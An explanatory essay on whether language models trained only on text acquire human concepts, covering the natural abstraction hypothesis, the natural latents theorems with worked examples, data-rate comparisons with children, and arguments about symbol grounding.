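# Does training on text alone give language models human concepts?

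## Human experience and text as two sources of concepts

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Language models can answer questions about snow, jealousy and the weight of a piano, although some have never received an image, a sound or a touch. People learn about these things by seeing snow, feeling jealous and trying to lift a piano, and by talking with others who have done the same. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether words alone could give a learner human concepts. The question also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some alignment researchers expect different minds that learn from the same environment to divide it into the same concepts. It is unclear whether this applies to a model trained only on text, because text and human experience may not count as the same environment.

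### How a text-only model learns

Training starts with a large body of text, which software splits into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The network takes in a sequence of tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the text reads "The pond froze, so the children put on their" and the next word is "skates". If the network gives "skates" a probability of one in four, its error is 2 bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability). At a probability of one half, the error would be 1 bit. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights in the direction that makes "skates" more likely in that context, and it repeats this process for trillions of tokens. Nobody tells the network what ice is, but anything that improves its predictions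 lowers the error, and that includes some facts about ice.

A text-only model is a language model whose training data contained no images, sound or video. Few of the leading models of 2026 fit that description. The GPT, Gemini and Claude families have accepted images since 2023 or early 2024, which makes them multimodal models: models trained on text together with images, sound or video. The Chinese company DeepSeek supplies an exception. DeepSeek (2026) describes its V4, released in April 2026, as a language model series, and SemiAnalysis' *推理仪表板 / 模型*, a dashboard that compiles developers' specifications, lists the larger version, V4-Pro, as text in and text out. Image input exists only in a separate experimental version of the smaller model. Text-only models are the cleaner test of what text carries, since whatever they have picked up about redness or weight came to them through words.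 (By 2026 some of those words were presumably the output of multimodal models, so the test is no longer perfectly clean.)

### Concepts, representations and how to compare them

A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a model that stands for an input. A concept here means an internal way of grouping and relating things that a mind or model uses across many judgements. Someone with the concept of a dog can recognise one, expect it to bark, and place it nearer to a wolf than to a car. Having a concept does not strictly require having a word for it. For example, Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that pigeons can learn the category "contains a person" from photographs and apply it to new ones.

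Comparing a person's concepts with a model's is harder than it sounds, because the raw materials do not match. A model may represent "dog" with several thousand numbers, and a person offers ratings or brain activity. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round this by ignoring the raw materials and comparing distances. The experimenter picks a set of items, measures how far apart each pair lies in one system, does the same in the other, and correlates the two tables. Here is an invented example with three items, a person and two models:

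| Pair | Person's rating of difference (0–10) | Distance in model A | Distance in model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog–wolf | 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| dog–car | 8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| wolf–car | 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Model A's column has a correlation of 0.92 with the person's. Model B puts dogs close to cars and far from wolves, and its column has a correlation of −0.79 with the person's. Three pairs are too few for these correlations to be statistically meaningful, so real studies use dozens or hundreds of items.

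RSA scores depend heavily on the choice of items. If half of the items are animals and half are vehicles, a system that can only tell animals from vehicles will still score well. RSA also does not measure grounding, the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world that it is about. Two systems could arrange the colour words identically even if only one of them had ever detected a colour.

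People do not all share one set of concepts for a model to match. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that clustered people's judgements about common nouns such as "penguin" and found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people. Each person assumed that the others shared theirs. The fair standard for a model is therefore whether its concepts are about as close to people's concepts as those are to one another.

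### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The expectation that different minds will share concepts has a definite form in alignment research. John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits it into three claims:

- The world abstracts well. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself can hold the information that is relevant far away.
- People use those summaries. They are the abstractions of everyday thought and language.
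- Other minds converge on them. A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same ones.

Wentworth's standard illustration is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Small uncertainties about where the balls started grow with each collision, until their exact positions and speeds are unpredictable. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain predictable, and the gas law uses these quantities. In symbols, let *X* be the full state of one part of the world, *Y* the state of a distant part, and *f(X)* a summary of *X*. The summary is good if P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *f(X)*), meaning that someone who has the summary learns nothing more about *Y* from the details. Wentworth applied the same idea to a water bottle in a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The bottle has about 10^24 particles,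 but six numbers describe its position and orientation.

The first two claims need testing against the real world. The third can be settled partly by proof. The natural latents theorem, a later result, gives conditions under which two learners must share such summaries.

Wentworth also offers an argument from babies, who seem to learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit pictures, and a rule for "apple" must classify each one as an apple or not. A learner that considered every such rule equally likely would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. So the baby must start with a short list of candidate rules, and natural abstractions would explain where that list comes from. This is a good argument that people share a short list, but a much weaker one that machines will share it too. Babies who hear "apple" have already spent months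 looking at objects, with brains that evolution shaped, and they might agree with one another simply because they are built alike.

A mind need not use every natural abstraction. Wentworth gives the example of a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island, who never encounter snow and so never form the concept. An alien that watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would likewise have no concept of trees. But Wentworth claims that the available abstractions are roughly discrete. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but no natural concept is arbitrarily close to "tree" yet different from it. On this view, data and values affect which natural abstractions a mind uses, but not which ones are available.

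Several readers objected to this at the time. Kaj Sotala pointed to traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer by tracking a third "reference" island against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island, which is sometimes imaginary, for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had as much trouble with Western bird's-eye maps. Both groups had the same kind of brain and sailed the same kind of sea, but their tools had led them to concepts that the other group could barely follow. Wentworth could answer that the world supports both sets of concepts, but the more concepts the hypothesis allows, the less it predicts about any particular learner. Another commenter distinguished physical concepts from social ones, arguing that a concept is recoverable from the world to the extent that it depends on the thing it describes, and less so where it depends on human evolution or culture. By that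 test, "tree" seems more recoverable than "justice".

Whether models have human concepts matters in practice because people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about quantum field fluctuations, to use Wentworth's contrast. A designer who wants an AI system to protect people must specify "people", and nobody can do that in terms of atoms. If the model already has the concept, training only has to point to it. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research agenda, suggests that if a model accurately represented human values as a whole, developers could build a fairly simple optimiser around it that takes that representation as its target. The agenda adds that this plan is far from sufficient.

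Holding a concept differs from valuing what it refers to. A swindler, for example, understands trust very well but does not value it. Even an AI system that did aim at the right concept could be dangerous, because the concept might cover only a small part of what people want. Wentworth gives the example of a system with a perfect specification of "strawberry on a plate", which would produce the strawberry on a plate but might take over the world in the process.

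The model's concept also has to keep matching the human one when something optimises for it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay that defends a more modest version of Wentworth's idea, illustrates this with image classifiers. A standard classifier agrees with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can make it label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, and the changes needed to fool those networks became ones that people could recognise. For example, to turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack drew a dark contour and reused the white as snow. The standard classifiers' concepts matched human ones on ordinary inputs but not on inputs optimised to fool them, so tests that use only ordinary inputs would have missed the difference.

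### What people take in and what models take in

A child gets much that a text-only model does not. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) lists three possible reasons children learn so efficiently. Evolution may have given them some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or at least a brain that acquires it quickly. They see, hear, touch, taste and smell the things that people around them talk about. And much of the language they hear comes in conversations they take part in, often simplified for them. Action belongs on this list too. It is central to Caroline Rowland and colleagues' account of language learning, which Technology Networks describes in *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI*. In that account, children create their own chances to learn by pointing, crawling and babbling. A child who wonders whether a cup will fall can push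 it off the table. A network training on a fixed body of text cannot do this, although later stages of training, in which people rate its answers, add a little interaction.

Unlike one person's experience, text pools the reports of millions of people and includes results from telescopes and laboratories that the senses alone can't supply. But people write for readers who already know what the world is like, so they tend to leave out the obvious and mention the unusual, which is known as reporting bias.

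People take in far more sensory information than language models trained only on text, but far less language. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects estimates of how fast information enters the human nervous system and how fast it comes out as behaviour.

| Stream | Estimated bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Light receptors for colour (cones), one eye | 1,600,000,000 |
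| Optic nerve, one eye | up to 100,000,000 |
| Speech, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Typing English | 10 |

The typing figure shows how such estimates work. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The calculation excludes how hard the typist hits the keys, because that doesn't change the text. Zheng and Meister find rates of the same order for tasks as different as typing, Tetris and memorising a deck of cards. They compare this behavioural rate of about 10 bits a second with sensory input of roughly a billion bits a second.

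Neuroscientists dispute how widely the lower figure, ten bits a second, applies. Xie and Alanwar report an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that it describes deliberate thought and leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which may carry most of a person's information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, adds that the rate measures only how quickly a person settles the outcome of a task, while much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body, the surroundings and shared context. The figure seems about right for language, but shared context matters more here than the exact number. Two people who have both seen a kitchen can convey a lot about one in a few words, whereas a text-only model has to learn what a kitchen is from the words themselves.

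Language models are trained on far more language than a person hears or reads. Frank estimates that a child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, or some 200 million by the age of 20. Ten to fifteen years of heavy reading can bring the total to 400 million. A 20-year-old who has heard a tenth as much talk and read little has met about 30 million. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. If a token counts as a word, that is between 80,000 and about a million times as much as a person meets by that age (somewhat less in practice, since many tokens are only parts of words). Frank's comparison, which used models from 2020 and 2022, gave a gap of three to five orders of magnitude, and the gap has since grown to between five and six.

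People take in more data than language models do if sensation is counted as well as text. At one bit per character, the 400 million words of a well-read 20-year-old come to about 2 billion bits, roughly what the cones of one eye can transmit in a little over a second. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets; Xie and Alanwar repeat the figure. Training sets have since grown. At about four bytes per token, a training set of 33 trillion tokens contains about 1.3 × 10^14 bytes, so the child has taken in about eight times as much.

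These ratios describe how much the channels can carry, not how much more a child learns about the world. Most of what the channels carry is repetition, because a living room looks much the same from one second to the next. Zheng and Meister give the example of kittens that experimenters raised among vertical stripes. Edges normally occur at all angles across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw a range of only about 40 degrees. Even if their brains adapted fully to this change, they learned log2(180/40), or about two bits, from a very long time spent looking.

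The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests something similar. If concepts are small summaries, any sensible learner discards nearly all of the billion bits a second, and text could in principle carry the part worth keeping. But people write down what they need to tell each other, which may not include everything their concepts contain. For example, when people describe a face in words after seeing it, they become worse at picking it out of a line-up. Xie and Alanwar cite a replication in which 22 laboratories found a drop of 16 percentage points when the description came after a 20-minute delay, but only 4 points when it came immediately. Much of what people use to recognise a face is missing from their descriptions of it.

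### Three readings of "same environment"

Whether a person and a text-only model learn from the same environment depends on whether "environment" means the world behind the data, the data themselves, or the demands the learner has to meet.

If the environment is the world behind the data, the answer is yes. The people who wrote the training text lived among the same solid objects, weather and animals as everyone else, at the same scale of metres and seconds. On this reading, the natural abstraction hypothesis is a bold claim about text-only models, since it predicts that their concepts will agree with human ones even though they learn through a different channel. The snow example fits this reading only loosely, because the islanders have no trace of snow, while a text-only model has trained on millions of sentences about snow by people who had experienced it.

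If a learner's environment is the data it learns from, humans and language models mostly have different environments. They share only the text that people read, and young children form plenty of concepts before they read anything. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats the senses as a separate layer of the environment and predicts that a creature that relies on sonar or smell will learn different abstractions from one that relies on sight. One commenter on the essay partly disagreed, arguing that agents with different senses should still arrive at many of the same abstractions, along with a few idiosyncratic ones. The disagreement is over how many abstractions such agents would share, which only experiments can determine.

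The demands on the learner are the hardest to judge. The essay compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but ended up looking alike because they all had to move fast through water. Squid are ocean predators too, but they have no backbone and look nothing like a shark. Similar demands produce similar solutions as long as the learners are similar enough to begin with. A person and a language model share at least one strong demand, which is to predict a great deal with limited resources, and this favours compact summaries in both. Their other demands differ. A person gets hungry and has to catch a falling cup before it hits the floor. A model in training has to predict wording, including spelling, house style and the habits of particular authors, which a toddler can ignore. *An Ontology of Representations*, a critique of several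 convergence hypotheses, accepts that environments strongly influence what learners represent, but argues that this influence depends on the scale at which a system operates and on who is observing.

An argument from "the same environment" to "the same concepts" can go wrong if "the same environment" changes meaning partway through. It is easy to accept that two learners share a world, but much of the evidence for convergence comes from systems that also shared their data or training objective. It is therefore weaker evidence about a learner that shares only the world.

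### Two routes to agreement

Suppose that a text-only model does arrange things much as people do. It could have got there in two ways.

A language model may have taken its arrangement of concepts from human writing. Words already group things. Anyone who writes "mug" has separated mugs from cups, and a model that predicts the word well will tend to adopt the distinction. Xie and Alanwar describe language as a shared codebook, in which a word is an index to an entry whose content is in speakers' heads. On their account, text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can recover which entries lie close together but has to infer from neighbouring entries the content that the senses would supply. An early reply to Wentworth noted that image models can also adopt human categories. Training a system to predict English captions along with pictures encourages it to represent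 the pictures in English categories, whether or not those categories match natural divisions in the world.

Alternatively, the model may have inferred the arrangement from structure in the world that the text reflects indirectly. For example, a corpus might never describe a certain valley but mention how long it takes to walk between its villages. A learner that worked out where the villages are could predict all the walking times from a few coordinates, and would do better than one that memorised the time for each pair. The map is then a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the learner infers to explain what it observes.

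Only the second route supports the strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a model that copies human categories gives no evidence about what an independent mind would find. The same question arises for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that models trained on different kinds of data are approaching a common representation of reality. Copying might work just as well for the practical aim of pointing a model at a human concept. It might even work better for "justice" or "politeness", which depend so much on human history that a mind studying only the physical world would have little reason to form them.

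A model can learn a concept by copying human usage or by recovering a feature of the world, and these routes are not always separable, even in principle. Wentworth agreed with a commenter that a concept with no basis in nature can become natural once enough influential agents use it, because others then need it to predict what happens. For example, anyone who wants to forecast where ships will sail next month must consider prices, so a model that learns about money from text is both copying a human convention and tracking a real feature of the world. Experimenters have a better chance of telling copying from recovery if they test physical facts that writers seldom state outright, such as the layout of a valley.

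## A theorem on when two learners must share concepts

Two learners can make the same predictions and still explain them with different hidden variables, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. This is a difficulty for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the learners' concepts might not match even if they agreed perfectly about the data. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* that the problem does not arise for one class of concepts. If one learner has such a concept, it can always be worked out from whatever the other learner uses in its place.

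### The set-up

Alice and Bob are ideal Bayesian learners, who assign a probability to every possibility and revise it by the rules of probability. Both predict a pair of observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two regions of a gas or two passages of text. Alice has a latent variable, *A*, that explains why the observables are statistically related, and Bob has his own, *B*. The theorems rest on two premises.

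- Agreement on Observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- Mediation: each learner's latent accounts for the whole connection between the observables. In Alice's model, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) × P(*X*₂ | *A*), so once she knows *A*, seeing *X*₁ teaches her nothing more about *X*₂. The same holds for *B* in Bob's model.

In *Natural Latents*, mediation only has to hold inside each learner's own model, so the theorem can apply even if Alice and Bob are both wrong about what causes what.

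A further condition, redundancy, identifies which concepts must carry over. A latent is redundant if either observable alone determines it, so that *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Real cases rarely meet this condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow a small error ε. They require H(*A* | *X*₁) and H(*A* | *X*₂) to be at most ε, where H(*A* | *X*) is the average uncertainty about *A*, in bits, that remains once *X* is known.

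A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. If the gas is divided into chunks that each contain a great many molecules, a thermometer in any one chunk gives the temperature of all of them, so temperature is redundant. Someone who knows the temperature learns essentially nothing about the molecules in one chunk by studying a distant one, so temperature also satisfies mediation. The speed of a particular molecule is not redundant, because it can't be determined from the other chunks.

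Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. For an exact one to exist, some quantity computed from *X*₁ must always equal some quantity computed from *X*₂, and that shared quantity must account for all the dependence between *X*₁ and *X*₂. The theorems don't establish whether such cases are common in the world, which is an empirical question.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem is that if *B* mediates between the observables and *A* is redundant over them, then *A* is a function of *B*.

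To see why, fix a value of Bob's latent. Given that value, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent in Bob's model. Now compute Alice's latent twice, once from *X*₁ and once from *X*₂. The two results must also be independent, since each depends on only one observable. But they are always equal, and this holds in Bob's model too because he and Alice agree about the observables. Two independent quantities can only match every time if neither of them varies (two coins tossed separately will sooner or later land differently). So each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* recasts the argument by treating a mediator as containing essentially all the information the two observables share. A redundant latent is part of that shared information, so the mediator must contain it.

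The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. If mediation fails by ε_med bits and redundancy by ε_red bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches nearly always give the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's true bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

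The second theorem gives the condition under which Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. If her latent mediates, she can be certain of this if and only if it is also natural. The "if" half follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" half, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. This is a valid mediator because anyone who already knows *X*₁ can learn nothing further from it about *X*₂. He could also use *X*₂, for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of each, each observable must determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

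Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is a language model. If the person's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of any latent variable the model uses to explain the same observables. The reverse need not hold, because the model's latent may contain much that the person's concept lacks, and the person may have no way to reconstruct it. Each latent determines the other only if both are natural.

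"A function of" is also a weak relation, as Bob's lazy choice shows. A learner that merely stored the first observable word for word would meet the guarantee, because the concept can be computed from the stored copy, but nobody would credit that learner with the concept itself. The theorem shows that the learner must have the information, but not that the information is in a convenient form or that the function for extracting it is short.

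Wentworth and Lorell argue informally for a stronger claim, that a system which has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to keep the natural latent and drop other information. Their reason is that a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, since every other mediator contains it. The claim seems plausible for brains and neural networks, but it is an expectation about learning and not part of the proof.

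The redundancy condition excludes less than it first appears to. A weaker version requires only that, after seeing one observable, a learner would gain nothing more about the latent from the other. For example, the temperature of a gas combined with the result of an unrelated coin toss passes the weaker test but fails the strict one, because no chunk of gas determines the coin. Dropping the coin and keeping the temperature repairs this. A 2025 proof that such a repair always exists had a flaw. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) supplied a new proof, which language models helped to write and the proof checker Lean verified. It shows that whenever a latent passes the weak test approximately, some latent passes the strict test with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Contributors soon cut that factor to 96, which is still large, since an error of 0.01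 bits could grow to nearly a whole bit. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is around 2.

### A bicycle in two passages

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a photograph of a bicycle, in which any one of many small patches is enough to work out the bicycle's colour. Text is different because writers choose what to mention. Suppose a bicycle is red, blue, green or black with equal probability, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty (two yes-or-no questions would settle it). Two people each write a passage about it. The colour always appears in passage 1 and appears in passage 2 half the time, whatever the colour is. We can ignore everything else in the passages.

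Alice explains the passages in the natural way, with the bicycle's colour as her latent. The colour satisfies mediation because once she knows it, she can predict passage 1 exactly, so reading passage 1 tells her nothing more about passage 2. But it fails redundancy because after reading passage 2, she is certain of the colour only half the time. The other half, she still has the full 2 bits of uncertainty, so the average is 1 bit.

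By the second theorem, some Bob must exist who predicts the passages just as well without having Alice's concept. He is easy to find. Bob's latent is simply what passage 2 contains, which is one of the four colours or no colour at all. If it is "red", he expects "red" in passage 1 too. If it is "no colour", he expects each of the four colours in passage 1 with probability one quarter. The two models give every outcome the same probability, as the cases involving red show:

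| What the passages contain | Alice's calculation | Bob's calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Red" in both | 1/4 (bicycle is red) × 1/2 (second writer mentions it) = 1/8 | 1/8 (latent is "red") × 1 = 1/8 |
| "Red" in passage 1, no colour in passage 2 | 1/4 × 1/2 (second writer omits it) = 1/8 | 1/2 (latent is "no colour") × 1/4 = 1/8 |

No amount of this kind of text would show that one of them is wrong. Yet Bob's latent leaves out half of the colour information. When it is "no colour", nothing in his explanation corresponds to the bicycle being green.

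The error formula leads to the same conclusion. Mediation holds exactly and redundancy fails by 1 bit, so the bound is 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 bits. That equals all the uncertainty there was to begin with, so the bound guarantees nothing. A tighter calculation, which tracks the two passages separately, lowers the worst case to 1 bit, and Bob reaches it. Alice also fails the weaker test of redundancy, because a reader of passage 2 would still gain 1 bit about the colour from passage 1.

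More text can fix this. Suppose twenty people write about the bicycle, and each independently has a 50% chance of mentioning its colour. Treat the first ten passages as *X*₁ and the other ten as *X*₂. The chance that ten writers all leave out the colour is 1 in 1,024, so each group leaves about 0.002 bits of uncertainty about the colour, and the bound falls to about 0.004 bits. Any learner that fully explains how the two groups of passages are connected must now have the colour in some form. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for rolls of a die.

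Adding more passages fixes the problem only if writers mention the colour often enough and their omissions are independent. If everyone leaves out the same thing, more passages don't help. All twenty might omit that the bicycle has a weight, for example, or that it would fall over if let go. So the guarantee is strong for things that text repeats from many angles, but it doesn't cover what writers consistently take for granted.

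The second theorem implies only that some possible Bob lacks the concept. A real model might well learn the colour of the bicycle as its latent, because that variable also helps to predict a third passage or because training happens to favour it. Experiments would have to determine whether it does.

### A reader and a person who sees

To apply the theorem to a text-only model and a sighted person, we need observables that both of them predict. A person has expectations about how the left half of a scene relates to the right half, but a text-only model assigns no probabilities to patterns of light, so Agreement on Observables cannot apply to sights.

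States of the world look more promising, but the model assigns probabilities only to tokens, whereas a person can assign one to the pond being frozen tomorrow. To treat one of the model's internal states as a forecast about the pond, someone must already have worked out that the state is about the pond, which is a large part of what the theorem was supposed to help with.

The observables that both learners certainly have are passages of text. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are passages, the theorem covers any human concept that each passage determines on its own, such as the colour of a much-described bicycle or whether a story takes place in winter. It does not cover the exact shade of the paint or the feel of the saddle, unless writers describe them so often that a reader could recover them from either passage. One commenter on *Natural Latents* raised a similar problem for AI systems with ordinary sensors,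 saying that people often care about things that the sensor readings don't come close to determining.

A person and a language model are unlikely to agree exactly on the probabilities of whole passages, though. Most readers have only vague expectations about details such as house style, which a model learns to predict. One remedy is to choose coarser observables, such as which colour word a passage contains rather than its exact wording. Another would be a theorem that tolerates small disagreements. The existing bounds tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but one author confirmed in the same discussion that the theorems are not always robust when the agents agree only approximately about the observables. A variant based on Solomonoff induction, a theory that favours hypotheses with short programs, is robust in this case.

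Wentworth and Lorell remark that *X* need not include everything either agent observes. Alice and Bob may have other observables on which they disagree, or which only one of them has. A text-only model's lack of sight and touch therefore doesn't violate the theorem's premises, although it is commonly given as a reason the model must have different concepts. Any concepts that are natural over the shared text must still be recoverable from the model, even if the person also uses them to recognise bicycles in the street. But the guarantee doesn't cover the rest of what the person knows. A sighted person's concept of red connects the word to an appearance, and the model only has to share the part of that concept that the text determines.

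We can identify the mediator in a language model. After processing passage 1, the model predicts passage 2 from its internal numbers, so in the model those numbers mediate between the passages. Any natural latent over the two passages is therefore a function of them. But this is close to Bob's lazy choice. In the usual design the model keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token, so it is unsurprising that a property of the text can be computed from them. Finding a compact variable that stands for the property and that the model uses would be informative, but researchers have to look inside the model to do that. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of the paper's authors warns that anyone who tries to apply the work directly to large language models is probably very confused about natural abstractions and language.

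### Whether real learners would meet the premises

Even people who accept the proof disagree about what it implies for actual AI systems, because they expect different things of the premises.

One objection is that an AI system will form human-like abstractions only if it starts from human-like priors (the assumptions a learner has before seeing any data). Wentworth, who is optimistic, has replied that data should swamp the prior for an extremely wide range of priors. This is a reasonable defence of Agreement on Observables, because learners with different starting points do tend to end up with the same predictions if they see enough of the same data. It helps less with the latents themselves. In the bicycle example, Alice and Bob could read such pairs of passages for ever without their latents converging. The reply also assumes that the learners see the same data. If a person's data are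 mostly sights and a model's are all text, more data will bring the person and the model closer only where their data overlap.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expects much less agreement. In 2022 he wrote that an AI does not think in human concepts and is utterly alien. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considered this disagreement the main source of their different outlooks. He put the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about it at 10–20%, and said that if natural abstraction did fail, a 99% chance of doom would seem reasonable to him.

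Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the 2022 statement. He expected an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with human ones when they serve purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap for concepts tied to actions and what things can be used for, and much less for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. His example is "easy to understand". An AI that has nothing like effort might have no general notion of ease, and instead sort problems by how they respond to seven different methods. He considers human values heavily reflective.

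The best reply to Yudkowsky is that a text-only model has to predict human effort as part of predicting text. Another participant in that discussion argued that anything which strongly affects human behaviour also helps to predict it, so an efficient predictor of people should represent their values fairly explicitly. "Easy to understand" may be absent from physics, but training text is full of people calling things easy, giving up on hard problems and explaining a point twice. I therefore expect Yudkowsky's gradient to be less steep for language models than for a system that learned only from physical measurements. His point about actions still applies, though, because a text-only model reads about lifting and catching but never does either.

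Wentworth himself gave the best argument for the other side. He imagined an AI that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. It could hold a conversation by simulating which sounds from its speaker would lead to which results, without ever having to reason with human concepts. Its model would contain all the information about people, as the first theorem requires, but in a form that nobody could easily pick out. This would become a problem when the system had to act on what people "would accept" with nobody present to ask, because its proxy for human approval might match actual approval only in the situations it trained on. Wentworth offered this as a toy model and doesn't expect real systems to work that way. No computer could run such a simulation, and a learner with limited resources needs summaries, which leaves the original disagreement about how closely those summaries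 would match human ones.

In *An Ontology of Representations*, a 2026 critique of convergence hypotheses, Margot Stakenborg accepts the mathematics of natural latents and agrees that today's models are converging, but she disputes the explanation. Language models learn from text that people wrote about things that interest them, and image models learn from photographs that people thought worth taking. She argues that both kinds of data come from one source, the human internet, so similar representations are to be expected. A model trained only on quantum simulations or protein folding might form concepts with no human counterpart.

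The theorem can't refute this, because it assumes the two learners agree about the observables. Two learners that agree because they read the same websites satisfy that assumption just as well as two that studied the world separately.

Stakenborg also objects to the gas example. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists divide its possible states into cells, and physics does not determine the size of the cells. If even the best case depends on an observer's choices, she argues, natural abstractions are not simply there to be found. A defender can answer that the variable in Wentworth and Lorell's example is temperature, which stays the same because changing the cell size only adds a constant to the entropy. But her broader point still holds, because the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂, and nothing in the proof ensures that very different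 minds would choose the same division.

The defender's best reply on shared data is that human data are evidence about the world. People kept words like "ice" and "heavy" because those words help with prediction, so human interests may filter out much of the world without adding much that isn't there. This argument is more convincing for "ice" than for "marriage". Stakenborg would answer that human interests still determine which parts of the world appear in a model's training data.

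Her account and the natural abstraction hypothesis both predict considerable agreement between current text-only models and human concepts, but they differ over how long that agreement will last. If models share human concepts because they learn from human writing, the agreement depends on how developers train them, and a system that gathered its own data at scales people never experience could lose it.

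## Arguments over whether text alone can give words their meaning

The natural latents theorem identifies information that two learners must share if they explain the same text. It doesn't settle whether anything inside a text-only model is about things in the world, such as ice or bicycles. Some linguists and philosophers argue that nothing in such a model could be, and the core of their argument predates language models.

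### Harnad's dictionary

Many AI programs of the 1980s manipulated symbols by rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. A programmer might read one symbol as "horse", but the program would have run the same way if everyone had read it as "tax". In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol in such a system could have a meaning that didn't depend on the people interpreting it, a question he called the symbol grounding problem.

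Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters the learner looks up is defined only by more strings, which must be looked up in turn. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the intuition is that the learner could continue indefinitely without ever connecting a string to the thing it refers to, such as a horse.

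Harnad's solution was to tie some symbols to the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes by sight could learn "zebra" from the definition "horse with stripes". When Harnad and several colleagues later analysed whole dictionaries, they found that about 1% of the words, suitably chosen, were enough to define all the rest. A learner seems to need some words tied to the senses before a dictionary is of any use, but several hundred could in principle be enough to learn the others from it.

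Language models represent words as lists of numbers instead of symbols. Training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts, so the numbers aren't arbitrary. But relations between lists of numbers seem no better than relations between strings of characters at connecting the word "horse" to actual horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

### The octopus

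Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the worry into an explicit argument about language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) It has three premises:

- Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
- A language model's training data contain only form.
- Form alone doesn't carry enough signal for a learner to work out the relation.

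They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much form it gets. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They write the meaning relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. To understand *e* is to recover *i*. For example, a listener understands "Open the window!" in this sense by working out that the speaker wants fresh air.

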